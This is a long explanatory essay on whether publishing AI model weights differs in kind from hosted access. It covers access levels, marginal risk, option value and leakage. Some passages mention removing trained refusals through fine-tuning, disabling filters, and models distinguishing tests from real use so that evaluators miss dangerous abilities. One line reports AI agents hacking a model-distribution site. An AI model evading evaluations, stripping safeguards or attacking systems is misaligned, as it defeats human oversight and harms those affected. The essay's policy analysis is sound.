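# Is releasing AI model weights a different kind of risk because it cannot be undone?

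## Model weights and the levels of access short of them

In an open-weight release, a developer publishes an AI model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Meta have published models this way. Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on computers they control and sell hosted access, which lets customers send requests through an app or a programming interface (API) and get answers back. A company can withdraw a hosted model, see what people do with it and change it for everyone at once, but it can do none of this with copies of published weights that people have already downloaded.

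Researchers disagree about how much that loss matters. Some think publishing the weights raises risk far more than any other way of giving people a model. Others answer that hosted models give nearly as much help to people who mean harm. Still others agree that publication is much riskier, but think developers can prepare for it by widening access in stages.

### What the file contains

A language model is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations plus a very long list of numbers, called weights. The operations combine the user's text with the weights, layer after layer, and produce a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The operations fit into a modest amount of code. The weights contain what the model learned in training, so whoever copies them copies the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing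 a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying one takes some storage and bandwidth, and the copy behaves like the original and has no technical link back to the company that made it.

Running a copy of the weights costs more than storing it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 405 gigabytes at one byte each and 810 at two. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Beyond Release* that the processors needed to run even the one-byte version cost at least $200,000, though users can rent machines by the hour.

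Custody means having a copy of the weights, whether the holder is one vetted laboratory or the whole public. Anyone with custody can alter the model, most importantly by fine-tuning, which is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour at a small fraction of the original cost. Distillation means training one model on another's answers so that it copies some of its abilities. It doesn't require custody, because a hosted model provides those answers to its users.

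Open weights differ from open source, a term that *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves for releases that include the training data and code as well. Many open-weight models also come with licences that set conditions. The licence for Moonshot's Kimi K3 requires large commercial hosts to sign a separate agreement, and early licences for Google's Gemma models reserved a right to restrict use remotely. Such terms give the developer a legal claim against a user it can identify, but no technical means of turning the model off.

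### From the chat window to the download

A host keeps the power to revoke access for one user or for everybody, to monitor use, and to patch the model so that the next request from any user goes to the corrected version. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it served through ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI restored the old version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published that August in a release it could not have reversed. People now download that model more than three million times a month.

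Between chat and public download lie several intermediate levels, which matter most to outside researchers who test models for dangerous abilities.

| Level of access | What the user can do | Revoke | Monitor | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat or API | Send prompts, read answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Token probabilities | Also see how likely the model rated each candidate token | Yes | Yes | Yes |
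| Hosted fine-tuning | Train a variant on their own examples, on the host's machines | Yes | Yes, including the training examples | Yes |
| Remote gradients and activations | Study and alter the internal computation through an interface | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weights examined on the developer's hardware | Inspect the whole model, take no copy away | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weights handed to vetted outsiders | Run, alter and copy the model on their own machines | By contract only | Only what recipients report | Only if recipients install the fix |
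| Public download | The same, for anyone | No | Only where a hosting company cooperates | Only if users install the fix |

Auditors call plain chat or API use black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares it to crash-testing a car, whereas someone with the weights could also inspect every component. Testers can learn much more from black-box access if they can also see token probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens, so testers can calculate how likely a rare and dangerous answer is without sampling a million replies in the hope of finding it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that a user can also infer the model's size and details of its architecture from these probabilities.

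With hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads examples, and the host trains a variant of the model on them and serves it. The customer changes how the model behaves without receiving its weights, and the host can screen the examples before training or delete the variant afterwards.

A deeper level of access lets a tester see the model's activations and gradients. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes while it handles a request; gradients measure how a slight change in each weight or input would change a chosen result. With both, a tester can search systematically for inputs that break the model's refusals, or look for knowledge that the model doesn't show in its answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any such analysis remotely but cannot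 copy the weights. Gradient-based attacks, study of the model's internal mechanisms and fine-tuning are all possible under this arrangement, and copying is the only item on the paper's list that requires possession of the weights.

Casper, Kolt and their co-authors point out, however, that an interface can withhold the weights and still return enough intermediate results for someone to reconstruct them. One remedy is to have auditors work in a secure room at the developer's premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear plants. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* instead proposes protected processors that give the evaluator analytical signals but never the raw weights, with a controlled channel for everything that leaves. Little of this is routine yet, and Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators often still get only black-box access.

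Once a developer gives weights to vetted outsiders, it can no longer control their use technically and must rely on the recipients' promises. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, judges restricted downloads unreliable as a technical control, because researchers share within their circles and the developer cannot see whether a recipient passes the file on. Restricted downloads do still make access harder for casual users. Public download removes most of the promises too. The developer can publish a better version or ask a website to stop offering the file, but the old copies keep working.

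### Safeguards inside the weights and around them

Developers use two kinds of safeguards meant to prevent misuse. They train the model to refuse certain requests, and the results of that training are stored in the weights. They also set up programs and procedures outside the model, such as filters that scan prompts and answers, checks on who holds an account, and limits on the number of requests. Someone trying to misuse a hosted model has to get past both kinds.

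Someone who holds the weights can run the model without the developer's filters, because the filters are separate software. Casper and colleagues call disabling them trivial. A developer can publish a filter with the weights, and a well-meaning business may welcome it, but using it is voluntary. The trained refusals are part of the weights, so removing them requires fine-tuning or otherwise altering the model. After publication, the developer can therefore rely only on protections built into the weights, including any removal of dangerous material from the training data.

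### From GPT-2 to the open-weight models of late 2026

The modern argument over release began with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared misuse and at first published only a small version with 124 million parameters (in practice, weights). It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. In the meantime, four research organisations studied the unpublished full model, and OpenAI drew up a legal agreement for sharing models between institutions. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought this approach was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt.

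Partners of OpenAI at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from each version of GPT-2 on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI released the full model partly because it considered the last increase small and had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It also acknowledged that motivated groups could build such a model without its help. By August, more than five groups had told the company that they had replicated GPT-2.

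OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages, starting with the smallest model. No stage could be undone once people had downloaded the weights, but the earlier models were weaker. After that, Solaiman's survey of releases up to 2022 finds, companies increasingly closed their most powerful language models or offered them through an API, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. Open release became an issue again in early 2023, when the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked soon after Meta had given them to approved researchers. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 that July, DeepSeek published those of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2.

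In 2026 the most capable open-weight models have come from Chinese companies, and at least one was released in stages by level of access rather than by model size. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, wrote that Moonshot made the model available through its API on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. For those twelve days, before it published the weights, Moonshot could revoke access, monitor use and patch the model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 and 93 days behind the best closed models, which the public can use only through a host.

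### Marginal risk and three claims that need separating

OpenAI's reasoning about credibility scores relied on what later writers called marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines the marginal risk of open models as the extent to which they increase the risk from deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. A model adds little risk by giving instructions that a search engine can find in a minute.

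Bengio and colleagues object to relying on marginal risk alone because each release becomes part of what people can already do, so the next developer measures its own model against a riskier baseline. If ten releases each raised the risk by 5 per cent over the previous level, they would together raise it by 63 per cent, yet each developer could truthfully call its own contribution small. GPT-2 is a mild example of this problem. Its score of 6.91 is close to 6.72, but OpenAI itself had released the 6.72 model three months earlier.

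Much of the dispute over open weights conflates three claims that need different evidence. One is that weight release differs in kind from hosted access. This claim is about control, so it can be established without measuring harm. Kapoor and colleagues accept it, listing the inability to rescind access and the difficulty of monitoring among the distinctive properties of open models. They then survey seven kinds of misuse, from scams to bioweapons, and find that most past studies don't clearly assess how much risk open models add. These positions are consistent, since GPT-2's weights can't be recalled any more than those of a 2026 model can, yet GPT-2 can do very little harm.

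Testing whether public weight release is also the largest single step in risk means comparing the harm it adds with the harm each lower level of access adds, including the move from no access to a chat window, which may bring in the most users. The answer could differ between models and between kinds of misuse. Release adds little risk, even though it is permanent, if hosted access already provides most of the dangerous help or if an equally capable and equally unguarded model is already on the internet. The largest increase in risk also need not come when the developer first loses control of the weights. That happens when it gives them to the first vetted outsider, but a single careful laboratory with a copy may add almost no danger.

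Neither of the other claims settles whether irreversibility should decide policy, which also depends on the benefits of release. Bengio and colleagues point to the benefits for researchers and poorer communities who could never train such models themselves, and they accept that these may outweigh the added risk when a model is too weak to be dangerous. Even people who agree on when developers lose control of a model draw different conclusions. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places the critical boundary at public download and infers that developers should specify which attackers they are testing a model against before they test it. Kapoor and colleagues accept the same loss of control but first ask for better measurements of marginal risk.

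## The case that weight release differs in kind

A developer that hosts a model lets people use it without giving them a copy, while a developer that publishes the weights lets people copy and modify the model as they like. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) bases an argument on this distinction and compares hosted access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. Shevlane uses the term "structured access" for an arrangement in which the developer limits what users can do with a model and also prevents them from modifying or reproducing it to escape those limits. If users could modify the model, they could remove the limits.

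Shevlane argues that a developer can't get the same effect by publishing some parts of a model and withholding others. Microsoft tried this in 2019 with its chatbot DialoGPT. Its makers worried about offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code that produces text. People either couldn't use DialoGPT at all or found substitute code online and could use all of it. Shevlane concludes that no level of disclosure gives people enough information to do good with a model but too little to do harm.

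A company that hosts a model can control its use more finely than one that releases the weights. In the early days of GPT-3, OpenAI let customers extract keywords from a passage, forbade them to produce spam, and decided case by case whether they could generate social media posts. It could enforce these rules because it saw the requests and could block accounts.

### Why a mistake would be permanent

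A developer that hosts a model can revoke access, monitor use and patch the model if it discovers that releasing it was a mistake. The case for a difference in kind is that a developer that publishes the weights gives up these powers permanently.

Once a model's weights are released, nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded. Websites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take the model down, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to many casual misusers, who may not find another copy. More determined people can use a copy that somebody has stored or posted elsewhere. The claim that release cannot be undone is therefore strongest for the users a developer has most reason to fear.

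The developer also can't see what people do with the weights in private. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer can't trace a particular misuse back to its source. It suggests watching indirect signals, such as modified versions that people post publicly and abuse of similar hosted models. Neither signal would reveal a group that modifies its copy and keeps quiet about it.

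A developer can publish a fix but can't make anyone install it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) adds that many users have a reason to refuse. A patch for ordinary software usually protects the person who installs it, but a safety patch for a model often removes an ability, so someone who wants that ability will keep the old version. Even users of ordinary open-source software often fail to install updates that would benefit them, sometimes because they don't know the updates exist.

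People also discover or create some abilities only after a model is released. In 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered one prompt at a time, but an open-source program called AutoGPT let them pursue longer tasks by generating follow-up prompts. OpenAI hosted both models, so it could monitor what AutoGPT's users did and cut off their access. When a model's weights have been published, an addition of this kind works on every copy people have already downloaded.

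People can also train new abilities into released weights. NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report by the US telecommunications agency, cites Evo, an AI model of DNA. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, less than a month after Evo's release someone had fine-tuned it on the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses, which infect humans. These viruses aren't known to cause disease, so the case is evidence of how quickly outsiders can extend a model, not of harm.

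Together these premises imply that if a developer misjudges a model's safety, the consequences last for as long as people want to use that model. Developers have reason to expect such errors. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so testers can miss dangerous abilities before release.

Some developers of open-weight models accept all this. Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own models. They note that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't withdraw them once they are public. If new evidence moves a published model into their "red zone" of unacceptable risk, they can recommend only measures for the rest of society to take. They conclude that developers should set a lower danger threshold for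 open release than for hosting, and should judge a model by the most a well-resourced group could get it to do through fine-tuning.

Proponents of this view differ in how much they claim. Shevlane makes the mildest claim, that revoking an ability is "much harder" once people have the software and that controlling a local copy is "an uphill struggle". This allows for technical controls such as expiring licence keys, or encrypted weights that work only with a secret key. Seger and colleagues write that release has no "undo" function, but their recommendation is narrower than that suggests. They oppose open release only for some highly capable models, "at least initially", and they tentatively conclude that openness will help attackers more than defenders.

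Casper and colleagues see no reliable way to stop people from using existing copies of a released model, though they grant that it becomes much less accessible when companies stop serving it. They treat the remaining risks as 16 open technical problems for research. Bengio and colleagues agree that release is irreversible but recommend no policy.

Defining release removes much of the difference between the mild and the flat wording. Casper and colleagues observe that a model isn't open-weight in the usual sense if it runs only on approved hardware or needs the developer's help to process each request, because its users can't run it independently. For weights that anyone can download and run, the flat claim that no one can undo the release is more accurate.

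### The value of waiting

Economists worked out how to weigh irreversible choices long before AI developers had to decide whether to release model weights. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied projects with uncertain environmental costs, such as building on wilderness. If people will later learn more about those costs, building now has a disadvantage beyond the expected damage, because it also gives up the chance to act on what they learn. Economists call the value of keeping that chance quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

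Fisher and Hanemann (1985) set out the reasoning in a two-period model in *Quasi-Option Value*. The following example applies it to weights, using invented numbers. A developer can publish an AI model's weights today or decide in a year, when it will know whether the model is dangerous. There is an 80 per cent chance that the model is safe, in which case having the weights public brings 10 units of benefit from the second year on, and a 20 per cent chance that it is dangerous, in which case having them public does 20 units of harm. Publishing today also brings a benefit of B units during the first year.

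- Publish today: B + (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 20) = B + 4
- Wait, then publish only if the model is safe: 0.8 × 10 = 8

Publishing today is better only if B is more than 4. A developer that ignored what it would learn by waiting would compare B + 4 with the 4 units it expects from publishing a year later without new information, and would publish today for any B above zero. The quasi-option value is the difference between 8 and 4, which here equals the expected loss that waiting avoids (0.2 × 20). In general, acting now is better in Fisher and Hanemann's model only when the first-period benefit exceeds the probability of the bad outcome times the loss it causes. The 10 units don't affect the comparison because a developer that waits still gets them.

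If B is 5, the developer should publish today, even though it can't undo the decision and will know more in a year. Arrow and Fisher stated explicitly that irreversibility lowers an action's net benefit but doesn't rule it out.

Hosting gives the developer a third option besides publishing and doing nothing. The developer can offer the model through an API for the first year, then publish or withdraw it depending on what it has learned. In the example, this is worth 8 units plus the first year's benefit from hosting. Publishing today is better only if open weights would bring over 4 units more than hosting in that year. The strongest argument for structured access is that it lets people use a model while the developer finds out whether publication would be a mistake.

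Waiting has this value only if someone will learn something and might act differently as a result. The source of the learning matters too. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information that arrives whether or not the project goes ahead from information that only the project can produce. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a field is worth developing, which strengthens the case for some drilling. If publishing a model were the only way to learn how it behaves in the world, that would likewise strengthen the case for publishing something.

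Model weights only partly fit this exception. Developers can learn a great deal from hosted use and from outside testers, as OpenAI did when evaluators found fault with its GPT-4o update. Publishing weights allows research that hosting doesn't, but is a poor way to learn about misuse because developers can't observe the most worrying users.

Delaying a release also has drawbacks. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* argues that waiting often reduces the total benefit of an action and sometimes means missing the chance to act. If a developer waits a year, a medical charity that needs a model it can run offline permanently loses a year of use. Keeping the option open may also be worth less than it appears. If another developer publishes an equally capable model next month, the first developer keeps its own choice open for the year but protects the world for only a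 month.

Governments face a similar problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma": acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. Option value has different implications for governments than for developers. A developer can keep its weights private while it waits for evidence, but if a government waits before regulating, developers go on releasing weights, which can't be undone.

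### How much worse could release be?

A simple calculation can turn the argument about control into a comparison of harm. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates for any real AI model. Suppose people misuse a model at a constant rate unless something stops them.

If the model is hosted, its owner takes d days to discover the misuse and r days to withdraw the model. Until then, filters and account checks reduce the harm to a share L of what it would otherwise be. L stands for leakage, so an L of 0.1 means that a tenth of the harmful use gets through. If the weights are public, the harm continues at the full rate for T days, the replacement time, until an equally capable and equally unguarded model is available elsewhere. After that the release no longer adds anything, because misusers could switch to the other model. The harm from release divided by the harm from hosting is then

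T / (L × (d + r)).

With 30 days to discover the misuse and 2 to withdraw the model, the ratio depends on L and T like this:

| Replacement time (T) | Tight hosted controls (L = 0.1) | Leaky hosted controls (L = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 days | 12.5 | 1.4 |
| 93 days | 29 | 3.2 |
| 180 days | 56 | 6.3 |

Two people can agree on every premise about recall, monitoring and patches and still disagree about whether release does 1.4 times as much harm as hosting (the top right-hand cell) or 56 times as much (the bottom left-hand cell). The 93 days in the middle row are the lag Raschka calculated for the best open-weight model. They give a rough idea of T for a company that published the best closed model today, if open-weight developers kept up their pace and their models were as easy to misuse.

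The speed of withdrawal matters much less. If the host needed 10 days to withdraw the model instead of 2, the figure of 56 would fall only to 45. Slow discovery has a larger effect, and a d of 90 days would lower the figure to about 20. But a host is usually slow to discover misuse because it looks like ordinary traffic, and such misuse also gets past the host's filters, so people who disagree about d often disagree about L as well.

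The ratio is the product of 1/L and T/(d + r), which represent two separate advantages of hosting. The first factor comes from the controls that work while the model is in service, and the second comes from the host's power to withdraw it. Only the second measures irreversibility in the strict sense. In the 56-fold case, the controls account for a factor of 10 and withdrawal for a factor of about 5.6. If the host never discovers the misuse, or discovers it only after a replacement has appeared, the power to withdraw the model gives no advantage and the ratio falls to 1/L.

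The model's most important omission is the benefits of release. Published weights let researchers, small companies and defenders do things they can't do through an API. A release that does 56 times as much harm as hosting may still be worthwhile if the harm from hosting is tiny, as it would be for GPT-2.

The model also unrealistically assumes a constant rate of harm. Misuse of published weights may grow as people share altered versions, or shrink as the intended victims improve their defences. The number of days of access would hardly matter for a single catastrophe, since one day could be enough. The model also assumes that removing safeguards from the weights takes no effort or money; the ratio would be lower if it did.

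T also depends on what developers do. Each release gives the next developer something to build on, so a series of releases can lower T for everyone. The objection that Bengio and colleagues raise against marginal risk then applies to the ratio too.

### One release binds everyone

Several companies may have similar models at the same time, and only one of them has to publish its weights to make the ability public. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses such situations. For example, many landowners could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one, Thomas Austin, who brought in a dozen or two in 1859 and reportedly expected them to do little harm.

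In their model, N agents all want what is best for everyone, and each forms its own estimate of the value of some action. The estimates are right on average but contain random errors. An agent acts if its estimate is above zero. If each has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful action to be good, the probability that at least one takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If an action's true value is −1 and agents' estimates of it have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, one agent acting alone will mistakenly take the action about 16 per cent of the time. The probability that at least one agent makes this mistake rises to about one half with four agents and 82 per cent with ten. This can happen even if nobody is greedy or careless, because the most optimistic agent decides for the whole group. The larger the group, the further the highest estimate is likely to be above the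 true value.

Bostrom and colleagues note that the problem is worse when nobody can undo the action. If one of ten companies wrongly judges its model safe to host, it can withdraw the model. If it wrongly judges the weights safe to publish, it cannot withdraw them, and the other nine companies' caution does not prevent the resulting harm. People in other countries bear the consequences too, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2026)* calls managing the misuse of open-weight models a shared international interest.

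Bostrom and colleagues propose that each agent hold back enough to cancel the bias. Agents can pool their evidence before anyone acts, or each can require a higher estimate of the action's value than it would if it were alone. In one version of the model, where true values vary as much as the errors do, the best rule for two agents is for each to act only if its estimate is above 0.54. For four agents, the threshold rises to 1.

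Unlike these agents, AI developers read many of the same safety evaluations, so their errors aren't independent and extra companies add less risk than the formula implies. But developers also compete for customers and prestige, which gives them reasons to publish that the formula leaves out.

The same mathematics is an argument against giving everybody a veto. If every one of ten parties had to approve a release, the most pessimistic would decide, and the group would hold back too many good models. Tse and colleagues describe what computer security would lose from such delay. With open weights, defenders can inspect and adapt a model, and run it on their own machines to look for vulnerabilities or respond to an attack, without relying on a few providers. They acknowledge that this lowers the overall risk only if defenders adapt faster than models improve and reach attackers.

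Critics of structured access also object that it concentrates power in the companies that run the models. Some users value published weights because no company can take them away. Shevlane replies that publication spreads the freedom to use a model but doesn't give people any power over how others use it. For example, a community can keep a model away from a government that would use it for political repression only while someone controls access. Shevlane concedes that when a company hosts a model, the company keeps that power unless governments or independent bodies help decide who gets access and on what terms.

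## The case that the difference is one of degree

People who think the difference is one of degree accept that nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded, but they deny that this makes publication a separate kind of risk. They think a model's danger depends on how many people can use it to do harm and how much it helps them do so. A cheap hosted model can be worse on both counts than a published one that few people can run.

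### What a download gives most people

Solaiman sets out six levels of release: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. As a developer moves toward fully open release, outsiders can audit and study the system more easily, but the developer has less control over its risks. Both change gradually, and no single step makes a safe system dangerous.

Solaiman and colleagues later distinguished availability from accessibility. A published model is available to everybody, but people can use it only if they have the computers, the skill and a workable interface. The processors for running DeepSeek v3, an open-weight model, cost at least $256,000 by their estimate, while DeepSeek's own API charged $1.10 for a million tokens of output. For the price of the processors, a customer could buy about 230 billion tokens from the API without knowing how to set up a server.

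Newer models need even more memory. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, has roughly 744 billion weights, according to Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter. It uses only about 40 billion of them for each token, which reduces the computation needed, but the machine still has to hold all of them in memory.

People with no technical skill can use a chat interface. Solaiman and colleagues cite reports that people consulted popular chat interfaces in connection with terrorist attacks and used early versions of ChatGPT and Google's Bard to write malicious code. If most harm comes from large numbers of unskilled people, the largest increase in risk may come when a company opens a chat service rather than when it publishes weights.

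But these prices overstate the hardware barrier. Tse and colleagues agree that only well-resourced groups can fine-tune and serve the largest models, but point out that one such group can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for everyone else. Other companies run open-weight models and sell access to them, so a user may not need their own processors or technical skill. DeepSeek also published small models distilled from its reasoning model R1, and some of them can run on a personal computer.

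A gradient can also contain a sharp boundary, and Zhang places one at public download. Cost and skill vary by degree on both sides of it, but the developer can withdraw the model only before the public can download it.

### Four kinds of leakage

Releasing a model's weights adds less risk if people can already cause much of the same harm with hosted models. People who make this argument use "leakage" to mean four different things, and a host can do more about some of them than others.

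A hosted model can give harmful answers when a user disguises a request or asks for something that also has innocent uses. Kapoor and colleagues showed ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2 code with a recently discovered security flaw, and both models identified the flaw. Someone repairing the code would ask the same question as someone attacking it, so the host can't tell from the request alone which of them is asking.

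Customers can remove a closed model's safeguards through hosted fine-tuning. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Zhan and colleagues did this through the model's fine-tuning API. The paper adds that removing safeguards from public weights is far cheaper and can't be reversed. A host, by contrast, can delete the altered variant or stop offering fine-tuning.

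Distillation lets a customer copy some of a hosted model's abilities into another model. The host can close the customer's account, but the customer keeps the new model's weights and can publish them. The copy is usually weaker than the original, and making it takes money and a reasonably good model to start from.

Finally, someone may steal or leak the weights. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that AI data centres may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers. It also notes that, as of December 2025, no theft of a model's weights had been publicly confirmed.

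In the earlier comparison of release and hosting, L is the share of harmful use that gets past the host's controls. Harmful answers and hosted fine-tuning raise L, but the host can still lower it or withdraw the model. Distillation and theft leave someone else with a model the host cannot control, so withdrawing the original no longer ends the harm.

Those who see a difference in kind can also use the last two cases to support their view. Theft is dangerous because the developer can't take the weights back from the thief, and they worry about publication for the same reason. Publication also makes the weights available to everyone, while a thief may keep them secret. In the first two cases, the existence of leaks shows only that L is above zero, so the argument depends on measurements of how large L is.

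### How much a host really controls

Kapoor and colleagues write that developers of closed models can restrict or block misuse "in theory". In practice, the host has to notice the misuse first. Users share passwords and screens, and thieves steal API keys, so the person using the model may not be the account holder the host checked. After the host closes an account, the user still has everything the model produced, including instructions and working code.

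Controls can also block legitimate users. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that distributes models, in July 2026. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Hugging Face used an open model to analyse the attack because its questions set off closed models' security filters. A count of blocked requests leaves out the harm done when a filter blocks investigators while some attackers get through.

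Many defences against misuse don't depend on the model's host. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) lists banks that block suspicious payments, social media companies that moderate posts, and suppliers of fertiliser and synthetic DNA that control who can buy dangerous ingredients. These defences work equally well against people using published weights.

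But saved answers are less useful than a working model. Someone planning a complicated attack will keep running into new problems, and can't ask the model about them once the host has closed their account. Losing access matters little only if they already have everything the attack requires. The AI Frontiers essay concedes that private weights and filters measurably lower risk at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that an open model is easier to misuse than its closed equivalent, all else equal. The weaknesses of hosted control therefore reduce the difference in risk between hosting a model and publishing its weights, but don't eliminate it.

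### Measuring the added risk

If hosted models also leak, the relevant risk is the harm that publication adds. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing this marginal risk and apply them to two kinds of misuse as things stood in February 2024.

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of real people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat: who would do what, and with what resources | Individual hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target acquaintances and public figures |
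| 2. Describe the existing risk without open models | Attackers already use automated search tools | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
| 3. Describe the existing defences | Defenders search for flaws too, and companies pay people who report them | Platforms take down known images, but the software is widespread |
| 4. Look for evidence of marginal risk | No known case of successful malicious use of open models | Users can fine-tune open models to depict a particular person; real victims exist |
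| 5. Ask how easily society could defend against the new risk | Models also help defenders find flaws | Stopping the spread of general image models isn't feasible, but removing versions made for this purpose is |
| 6. State the assumptions and uncertainties | Defenders will keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models already released, even if future ones are safer |

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" rates the marginal risk as low for finding software flaws and considerable for non-consensual sexual images. The second result is a problem for anyone who treats marginal risk as a reason to ignore irreversibility, because better safeguards on future image models won't help much when people already have the old ones.

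The team then checked seven earlier studies, one for each kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. A study of personalised scam emails barely covered how well email services and operating systems already block them. One on disinformation showed that models make false content cheaper to write, but left out the cost of running fake accounts and evading moderators, which is probably larger. A biosecurity study didn't compare a model's help with information already on the internet, or address whether people might get the same help from a closed model by bypassing its safeguards. The cybersecurity analysis by Seger and colleagues identified no particular attackers and gave no evidence that open models had contributed to any incident.

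The studies of voice-cloning scams and non-consensual sexual images made little or no comparison with closed models. Only Thiel and colleagues' study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material completed all six steps. It found that computer-generated images made up less than 1 per cent of the abuse material on the forums it examined, that most of them came from versions of Stable Diffusion, and that users had disabled the model's watermarking.

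Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't show on its own that open models add risk. They also admit that their framework leaves out unknown risks and doesn't weigh marginal risk against the benefits of release.

Some of the findings by Kapoor's team are now out of date. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his position after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October". He builds open models, so he had no obvious commercial reason to raise the doubt. In September 2026, Anthropic argued that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 posed a major cyberattack risk because anyone could download and modify it. Anthropic sells competing closed models, but its claim is still relevant to step 4, where Kapoor's team had found no known case in early 2024.

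The risk a release adds also depends on which models it is compared with. Zhang reports that when OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before publishing it, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. Compared with those open models, gpt-oss-120b added almost nothing to the biology risk.

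Bengio and colleagues' objection to ever-rising baselines applies here too. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging each open release against earlier ones a "slippery slope". Hosted models are also an unreliable baseline because their owners can withdraw them. If that happens, the published model will have added more risk than anyone measured at its release.

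The two sides also disagree about who has to prove what. The AI Frontiers essay argues that governments should restrict open models only on confident evidence of unacceptable risk. NTIA concluded in 2024 that the evidence didn't yet justify restrictions, but recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor the risks and act later. Supporters of closed models can answer that because nobody can see what people do with downloaded weights, evidence of misuse will always be scarce. A lack of reported cases is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a published model than for a well-monitored hosted one, though this doesn't prove that hidden misuse is common.

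### Permanence as a benefit

Publishing a model's weights also protects people who depend on the model, because nobody can withdraw it afterwards. In June 2026, as Lawfare reported, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Nobody could have withdrawn copies that people were running on their own machines.

Gladstein makes this argument on behalf of dissidents in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, 2026). He works with the Human Rights Foundation, which trains activists to use AI. A company that hosts a model can read a protest organiser's questions, and a government can demand them or a spy can steal them. Many activists also lack the bank cards that closed services require. Running a model on their own computer avoids both problems.

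Hardware limits this benefit just as it limits misuse. Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the AI assistants activists need. An activist who rents a larger machine has to trust the company that owns it. So people who argue that few can run a powerful open model can't also claim that publication lets every dissident use one. Falling hardware prices would allow more dissidents to run these models, but also more attackers.

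Researchers benefit more directly from fixed weights. A host may change a model without notice or retire it, and then nobody can repeat an experiment on the original version. Kapoor and colleagues say that closed developers have already undermined reproducible research by retiring models. Closed models' safeguards can also obstruct research. One team wanted to simulate how people behave online, including their abusive posts, and most closed models would have suppressed that output.

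A company that hosts a model could promise to keep giving researchers supervised access to old versions. Researchers could then repeat many experiments without public release, though they would depend on the company to keep its promise. Published weights are not enough for some research either. For example, researchers also need the training data to find out where a model's biases came from.

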